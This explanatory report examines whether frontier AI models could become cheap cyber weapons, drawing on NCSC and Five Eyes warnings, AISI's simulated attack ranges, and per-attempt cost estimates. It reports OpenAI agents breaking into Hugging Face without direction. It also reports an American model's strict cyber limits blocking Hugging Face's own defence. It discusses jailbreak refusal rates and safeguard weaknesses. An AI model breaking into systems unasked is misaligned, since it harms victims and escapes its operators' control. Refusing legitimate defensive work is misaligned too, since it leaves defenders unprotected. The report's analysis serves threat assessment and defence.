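# Could frontier AI models become cheap and easy to weaponise? The argument, the evidence and the worst cyber scenarios

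## What it means to weaponise an AI model, and the argument about cheap access

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can write software, search it for flaws and operate other programs. Both defenders and attackers of computer systems want these abilities. Since 2024, security agencies and AI companies have warned repeatedly about attackers using these models. They fear that one person with a model and a modest budget will soon be able to carry out an intrusion that once took a trained team. A stronger version of this view is that human attackers with cheap, capable models are a greater danger than models that pursue their own aims.

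### Models, flaws and attackers

Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor their requests, restrict the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and then run and modify it on their own machines. Nobody can recall it afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations pointed out in *Beyond the binary* that people can also retrain such a model to get round its protections.

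Developers call those protections safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and ban accounts. Safeguards can fail even on closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts for policymakers, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past them about half the time. Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another.

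Safeguards can also obstruct honest users. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, but ran into its strict limits on cyber work and turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

An agent is a model with tools and a goal that plans and acts over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can use what it learns at one step to choose the next, and continue for hours if needed. Most of the current worry about cyberattacks is about agents, because an attack is a long chain of small tasks, and someone using a model that can only advise still has to do those tasks themselves.

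An attacker looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in how someone has set it up. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in the glossary to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that a zero-day becomes a "known" vulnerability once the maker issues a fix. Attackers can still use a known vulnerability against anyone who has not installed the fix. Operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power plants, can go without the fix for a long time.

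In January 2024 the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* sorted attackers into three bands by skill and resources. The top band held highly capable states, with plenty of money and expertise in both AI and hacking. The middle band held other capable states, companies that sell intrusion tools to governments, and organised crime groups, all skilled but with fewer resources. The lowest band held less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

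The same model helps each band differently. Uplift is the usual word for how much more an actor achieves with a model than with the tools they already had. A state service with its own exploit writers may gain only speed, while a novice may gain an ability they never had. Proliferation is the security term for the spread of an ability to more actors, including those with less skill and money.

### When an ability becomes a weapon

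In security, "weaponise" often has the narrow meaning of turning a vulnerability into a working exploit. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* uses the word this way when describing Claude Mythos Preview, an agentic model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says the model can find zero-days and then weaponise them. A model can weaponise a vulnerability in this sense by itself in a laboratory, with no victim.

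The argument about cheap access needs a broad definition of "weaponise". In this sense, someone weaponises a general model by turning its abilities into a working means of attack and using it. The model must be capable enough, and the person must have access to it, be able to afford it, want to do harm, and have whatever skills the model does not supply.

An attacker with a working exploit still needs other skills that are easy to overlook: choosing a victim, getting in, moving from one machine to others, avoiding notice and turning the result into money or damage, such as a ransom payment or a power cut. In its 2024 ratings, the NCSC expected AI to give novices a significant boost in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software, but no uplift in moving through a network after the break-in. Those ratings are now out of date, but they show how a model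 can help a novice greatly with getting in and not at all with the steps that follow. The more of those steps an agent can complete, the less the human needs to know.

Suppose a government security team uses a model to find a serious flaw in the software that hospitals use for patient records. Teams like this exist. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports a talk by Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, on the UK government's use of frontier models to discover vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. The team in this example has access, money and skill, but it has not weaponised the model, because it has no wish to hurt a hospital and reports the flaw to the software's maker, who writes a fix.

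A criminal with the same finding has a motive to use it, and access and price have evidently been no obstacle. Whether the model is a weapon depends on the remaining steps between finding the flaw and locking up a hospital's network. If an agent can carry them out, the criminal needs little beyond the intention to attack. If neither the criminal nor the model can, the finding is worth only what a more skilled buyer will pay for it.

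A defender's work can also help criminals. Once the maker publishes a fix, attackers know that the flaw exists and can target any hospital that has not installed the fix. The NCSC noted in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

This definition requires a person with a motive, so it excludes an agent that breaks into a company unasked. That is misalignment, in which a model pursues something nobody asked for, rather than misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm. The victim may not notice the difference, but the two have different causes and remedies.

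### The argument in seven premises

Spelled out, the case for treating cheap access as the main cyber danger from AI has seven premises:

1. Models can carry out serious attacks with little expert help.
2. Running them costs far less than the expertise they replace.
3. The ability soon reaches models without enforceable safeguards.
4. Enough people will use it.
5. Defenders cannot close the gaps in time.
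6. The harm could be catastrophic.
7. This danger exceeds that of models acting on their own aims.

The skill that cyberattacks require has historically kept many people from carrying them out, and the claims about ability and cost amount to saying that it no longer will. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's data on misuse, observed that most would-be attackers used to lack the skill for a full attack, from first entry to theft or destruction. It concluded that this barrier is weakening.

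The argument depends heavily on the third premise. If capable models stay behind closed services, developers can cut attackers off, though imperfectly, and the argument is much weaker even if the models are as capable as anyone fears. Attackers don't need the best model, however. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups can do real harm with capable mid-tier systems. Its president, Greg Brockman, says open-weight models with cyber abilities are only months behind the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

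What counts as "enough people" depends on the harm. A lasting rise in ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, would need many willing criminals, while one determined group might be enough to disable a regional power grid. An argument that combines the number of people willing to commit common crime with the severity of a blackout is therefore somewhat misleading.

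The premise about defenders matters because more attacks don't necessarily cause more damage. Attempts could increase tenfold with almost no increase in successful attacks, provided that owners fix their systems fast enough. The premise about catastrophe is weak as worded, because almost anything *could* be catastrophic if the odds are allowed to be small enough. It supports a policy only if the odds are high enough to plan around, and a story in which everything goes wrong at once does not show that they are.

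### Who has made the argument

The NCSC's 2025 assessment is the most careful official version of this argument. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the proliferation of AI-enabled tools would give more state and non-state actors the means to break into systems. British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary in which phrases like "highly likely" each stand for a range of likelihood. The NCSC said skilled criminals would find ways round the safeguards on available models and sell the result as a service to novices. The novices' abilities would improve "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

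The NCSC expected a "digital divide" in cyber defence. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it expected some systems to keep pace while a large proportion became more vulnerable. It was less certain about critical systems facing advanced attackers, seeing a "realistic possibility" that they would become more vulnerable if protective measures lagged or stayed the same.

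This falls some way short of the full argument. The NCSC thought that only highly capable states would harness AI's full potential in the near term, and it called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027. The second forecast now looks too cautious because of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 with no person directing them, though the NCSC did warn in its assessment that technical surprise was likely.

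In a newer NCSC judgement, chief executive Richard Horne said in a 2026 lecture that attackers would "highly likely" use AI by 2028 against known vulnerabilities in the ageing technology of Britain's critical infrastructure, as ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reported. Owners have left these flaws unfixed, so the forecast does not depend on attackers having new zero-days. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Horne also traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on that infrastructure to hostile states. These are mostly not the newcomers whom cheap models would bring in. If the argument about cheap access is right, newcomers will make up a larger share of attackers, but the threat is already serious without that change.

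The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a more urgent warning. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency published on 22 June, the heads of six cyber agencies wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

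The agencies' "months" refers to how soon frontier models will exceed what industry expects, which is a claim about the models' ability. The agencies did not forecast whether that ability would reach models outside anyone's control. CyberScoop went further than the text when it took them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, despite the AI companies' efforts to restrict them. Most of the agencies' advice is familiar: installing fixes faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting who can access what.

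AI companies have been more willing to talk about spread. In August 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the Guardian that people should prepare for AI cyberattacks that are "ongoing" and "persistent". Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader* notes that Lehane also warned against open-source models, many of them Chinese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) took him to mean that such attacks will become routine. Lehane's warning about open models may be right, but it is convenient for OpenAI, which sells closed models that compete with them, and that is a reason to look for other evidence.

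Days later, on 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter signed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported. The letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts far more widespread and sophisticated attacks "in the coming months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summed up the danger as sophisticated abilities becoming cheaper and more accessible to attackers, but the letter mentions falling costs only as a benefit to defenders. The signatories think defenders still have a "limited window" in which they can close the gaps, if they get the tools and the money.

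The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives the fullest statement of the theory behind these warnings, under the name "Proliferation by Default". It argues that AI can help to design cheap and highly lethal weapons, and that the price of the AI that does so will keep falling. Together, these claims imply that the means of mass destruction will spread by default, that is, unless governments intervene beforehand, and the essay calls for action.

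The essay argues that a weapon is vulnerable to this process when knowledge is most of what it takes to make one. A nuclear weapon still requires enrichment plants, no matter how good the advice. Biological weapons are more vulnerable. The essay cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had ample money but failed with anthrax because it cultivated a harmless vaccine strain. Cyber weapons are the most vulnerable because they depend almost entirely on expertise. The essay leaves open whether attack or defence would win a contest between AI systems, but argues more firmly that attackers will have the advantage against old, poorly maintained systems on which a great deal depends.

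This reasoning supports the first three premises better than the later ones. Expertise may be nearly the whole cost of making a cyber weapon, but using one also requires getting past a particular victim's defences, and a criminal who wants money has to collect it without being caught. Cheaper expertise only partly lowers those barriers.

### Why the seventh premise needs its own comparison

The first six premises, if true, establish that misuse is a large danger. They do not yet show that it is the greater danger, which is the seventh premise, because that comparison requires measuring both dangers.

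A rough accounting makes the gap visible. The yearly harm to expect from misuse is roughly

people with access and a motive × attacks each attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

For misaligned models the corresponding product is

agents in operation × how often each acts outside its instructions × chance that controls fail to stop it × damage when they do.

The first six premises concern the top line. They don't cover how often agents exceed their instructions or how well their operators contain them, so all six could be true even if the lower product were larger.

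The two lines also share a cause. An agent that can complete an attack with little expert help is more useful to a novice and more dangerous if it starts an attack by itself. Evidence for the first premise therefore tends to raise both totals. The Hugging Face break-in did so because it can be cited to show what criminals will soon be able to do, and it is also a case of agents doing it without a criminal. TechInformed reported that investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from five days in July, and that an independent assessment put the number of participating agents at about 700. OpenAI concluded in its own report that capable agents can get into other organisations' systems without human direction.

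OpenAI staff have nevertheless come close to saying the seventh premise is true. At the Black Hat security conference, according to Cybersecurity Dive, they presented the episode as a preview of constant attacks by malicious people using powerful open models that no leading AI company can contain. The speakers work for the company whose agents did the hacking. Cybersecurity Dive described the autonomous hacks as "effectively innocent mistakes", but that description is about motive, while the comparison depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

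The official warnings don't support the premise, because neither the NCSC's 2025 assessment nor the Five Eyes statement compares misuse with models acting on their own aims. *AI and Cheap Weapons* discusses both, and treats the loss of control over a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability in every field, as a possible cause of human extinction. Evidently, one can accept most of the argument about cheap access without accepting its last step.

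People disagree partly because they measure danger differently. Given the same facts, someone who counts incidents may rank misuse first, while someone who gives most weight to the worst imaginable outcome may rank misalignment first. Some incidents will also be hard to classify. If a criminal uses an agent to attack one company and it spreads to forty others, the criminal has both misused the model and lost control of it.

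## How much of a cyberattack a model can carry out alone

Much of the public evidence for the first premise, that models can carry out serious attacks with little expert help, comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, some before their release. It measures cyber ability with short tasks that each test a particular skill, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete reliably, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack.

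### Short tasks and time horizons

Many of the short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts these tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert task typically requires more than ten years.

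Models have progressed through these levels quickly. In early 2024 they completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed half. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI rates each task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

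AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate their doubling time. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025, but in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. This raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives for software engineering from the results of METR, a research non-profit that does similar measurements.

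The next models did too well for AISI's tasks to measure their full ability. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long a model can work on a problem. AISI keeps the limit low to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

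Both models were well above the earlier trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The longest tasks are also few in number and have the fewest human timings. The trend up to February 2026 is therefore better established than any estimate for later models.

### From half an attack to a whole one

A model can do well on every short task and still fail to combine the skills involved into an attack. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic for judging advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began to build its own cyber ranges.

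The best known of them is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the aim as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. It groups the steps into nine milestones and gives each attempt up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit on the short tasks. AISI has published two estimates of how long the attack would take a human expert, 14 hours and 20 hours. This report compares the first complete runs with the 20-hour estimate because both appear in AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview.

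*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing that a model used during an attempt produced about the same amount of further progress, and performance had not levelled off at the largest budgets. A model's score on a range therefore depends on its computing budget, and an attacker willing to use more computing than the testers did might get further with the same model.

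Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models before Mythos Preview, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. These figures imply that its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the improvement came from the three completed attempts.

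A version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development finished in six of ten attempts. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new model. GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. With so few attempts, some of the difference between the two models could be luck.

In a chain this long, a modest improvement in reliability at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish only about 3% of its attempts. To finish 30%, it would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and to finish 60%, about 98.4%. Real agents can retry and real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures illustrate the effect and are not estimates for any actual model.

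Unfinished attacks can also have some value to an attacker. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to do so.

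A test by Booz Allen, an American government contractor, supports the same conclusion. Townsend (2026) reported in October, in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's industrial laboratory. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from a compromised outer system to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen had isolated the laboratory from the outside world, so the test is evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar equipment, but not that they can succeed against a working plant with staff.

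The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets in important respects. AISI says its ranges at that time had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. Their designers had also built in the weaknesses that made the attack possible, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. RAND likewise urged testers across the field to include defenders who respond, rather than only passive targets.

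The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains the speed of this progress with AISI's view that the ability to attack is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If AISI is right, a developer cannot easily leave this ability out of a model that customers want for ordinary software work.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, to address these weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2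 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The network had many of the protections that security advisers recommend. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each computer.

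The Last Ones tested whether a model could find and follow a path that the designers knew was there. Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find a weakness that experienced people had tried to avoid leaving. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the company's research systems and gave them no guidance on how.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, although AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

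| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; average of 16 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
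| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model never fails, since a model with an 80% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of achieving them. Even so, this performance is much more reliable than any AISI had reported from its easier ranges seven months earlier.

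GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster than GPT-6 Astra, taking a median of 15.4 hours per success against 42.6, and it cost less than half as much to run. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the budget AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. Many headlines cited its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and some coverage compared that with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, rather than human attackers with AI ones.

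CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The finding bears on the first premise, because a common reason for doubting that models could replace experts was that they only recombined known techniques. Those techniques were apparently not enough on Zero Energy, and the models went beyond them.

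GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, although their scores on tests of individual skills differed only modestly. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, ran those tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Tests of separate skills may therefore give little warning of the point at which a model can carry out a whole attack.

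This surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that progress is slowing.

### A hardened network with nobody watching it

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team or AI system to respond to signs of an intrusion. This is the most important limit on the result, because a watchful defender would have time during a 15-hour attack to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. AISI accepts that the test provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network.

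Irregular's evaluation makes that gap more significant. On its evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was better at finding and exploiting flaws. A version of Zero Energy with alert defenders might therefore show a smaller difference between the two models than the undefended version did, but nobody has published such a test.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict AISI's finding that the same model defeated a hardened network in every completed run. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations tested different things and that "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy was much more secure than AISI's earlier ranges, but its makers could have made it more secure. AISI had to turn off one Windows protection because it did not work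 well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.

The meaning of the word matters because OpenAI uses it to define "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI says its own results support that rating. Those results are relevant to the second criterion, but they are not evidence that the model can break into many real critical systems.

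A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore not a reliable measure of breaking in from outside. The error affects the comparison with the earlier ranges less, because those also began after the initial break-in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

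Other features of the range are harder to weigh. It was smaller than most corporate networks, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. It had no real users who might notice a suspicious message or be tricked by one. It also lacked the forgotten old systems that build up in real companies and often help attackers. The models had no internet access. A real company could well be easier to attack than Zero Energy, provided that nobody there is watching for attacks.

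AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on it. That is a fair description of the models' ability in this environment. The result may not be a floor in other environments, because active defenders could make the attack harder and lower the models' success rate.

The NCSC published its own response on the same day, Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

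This is a judgement about what organisations should prepare for. The study does not show that real companies would fall as reliably as the simulated one, because it left out many of their defences and some of their weaknesses. But the advice to reduce exposure to the internet fits the result well. An attacker with a foothold got through the simulated company's carefully built internal network every time, which gives organisations more reason to prevent a foothold and less reason to assume that internal barriers will stop an attacker who gains one.

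### What a person still has to supply

The first premise also requires that the attacker need little expertise. The models needed no human expertise once a run on Zero Energy had begun, but AISI's staff had already given them tools, connected them to the target and chosen what they should do there. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the study does not show how well a novice could use them.

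RAND's work suggests the preparation is becoming less of an obstacle. Novices used to need enough skill to write their own scripts, but an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code now writes and runs them on request. RAND acknowledges that some people without a technical background may still find such an agent daunting to install, but expects this barrier to fall rapidly, partly because chatbots can help.

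The objective on Zero Energy was also narrow. A criminal with administrative control over a company's research systems could probably steal or lock up a great deal, but the models did not have to pick a profitable victim, negotiate a ransom or stay hidden for weeks. The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. In November 2026, the best models could take over a fairly well-secured but unwatched network without an expert directing them, if they started inside it. The published tests do not show whether they could break into a company from outside when its security team is alert. The Hugging Face break-in involved a live company, but hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI says Astra was not one of the models involved.

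### The model and the public product

AISI tested all three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled to find out what the models could do. AISI says the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Someone who asked the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would have to get past its refusals and then past the monitoring of their account.

OpenAI has made its models harder to misuse for cyberattacks. It reports that in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that the launched version of GPT-6.2 Astra had tighter safeguards for the more dangerous kinds of cyber work than the version AISI had tested.

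At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one request in twelve gets through. It is unclear how much this helps an attacker. A whole attack needs the model to comply over many hours, not just once, and every failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to spot the account. But an attacker can keep trying for as long as the account lasts. In its trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, AISI said it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. For some kinds of malicious request, the effort its experts needed to get past the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

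OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of the model that refuses fewer cyber requests, through its Daybreak programme, and continues to monitor how they use it. AISI's results are a better guide to what these users could do than to what an ordinary subscriber could. They would also be a better guide to what an attacker could do with an open-weight model of the same ability.

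## What an AI-run attack costs

The second premise is that running a model costs far less than the expertise it replaces. Most published prices are very low, but nearly all of them are for attempts and successes in tests. A successful simulated attack costs more than a single attempt, because some attempts fail. A successful attack on a real target costs more still, and a crime that makes money has further costs after the break-in.

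### One attempt

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an NCSC estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. No public model completed the attack, but for that money the best one got through more than half of it, nearly six times as many steps as the best public model had managed eighteen months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives similar figures. An attempt at The Last Ones that used the full 100 million tokens cost an estimated $85 or so with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models. AISI based these figures on developers' advertised prices for their own services, but it ran the open models through other providers, so the real computing costs may differ.

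The $85 works out at 85 cents per million tokens, although Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. This is probably because an agent rereads much of the same material at every step, and developers charge far less for text the model has already processed (OpenAI's discount is 90%). Multiplying an agent's tokens by the list price will therefore overestimate the bill several times over.

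Another reason price per token is a poor guide is that models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks. The two therefore cost about the same per task at their highest settings. Sol, the model with the cheaper tokens, failed every time on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

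The price of an attempt also depends on when the tester stops it. AISI found that models get further with more computing, so a higher limit makes failures more expensive but success more likely. A low limit may therefore make each attempt cheaper but raise the average cost of a success.

### One success

If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the expected number of attempts per success is one divided by that chance. So

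expected price per success = price per attempt ÷ success rate.

If each attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, the average cost per success is about $283. This assumes that failed and successful attempts cost the same. In practice, a failing agent may use its whole budget while a successful one stops early, so failures would account for more of the total cost.

The success rate is often the least certain number in a cost estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step simulated attack. The model completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. At the usual 95% level of confidence, one success in ten is compatible with any success rate from about 0.25% to 44.5%, so the expected number of attempts per success could be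 anything from about 2 to 400. If an attempt cost $50, the best single estimate of the cost per success, based on a 10% success rate, would be $500, with a plausible range of about $110 to $20,000.

The results on Zero Energy are much more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which implies a success rate of at least about 74% at the same level of confidence. Constantin gives its median cost per success as $168. Even if the true success rate were 74%, attempts at $168 each would cost about $227 per success. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429.

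The cost fell from $429 to $168 between two models released about two months apart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the new models produce better results with fewer output tokens. Prices like these go out of date within months, so a figure from the spring is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay in December.

The most widely quoted figure, $50, was the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and an attacker cannot choose to pay for only the fastest run. Thesis9 points out that this was the model's best result, not a typical one.

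| Published | What the price bought | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One attempt at a simulated company network | About £65 | No public model finished |
| July 2026 | 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | Neither finished |
| July 2026 | The same, GLM-5.2 | About $46 | Did not finish |
| July 2026 | The same, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Did not finish |
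| December 2026 | Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra, median | $429 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, median | $168 | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | About $50 | Best of the 12 |

A low price per run does not make an attack cheap if the model never completes it. A hundred attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $119, less than a typical success by GPT-6.2 Astra costs on a harder network, but all of them might fail. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will tend to fail at the same point each time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from too little hacking skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan.

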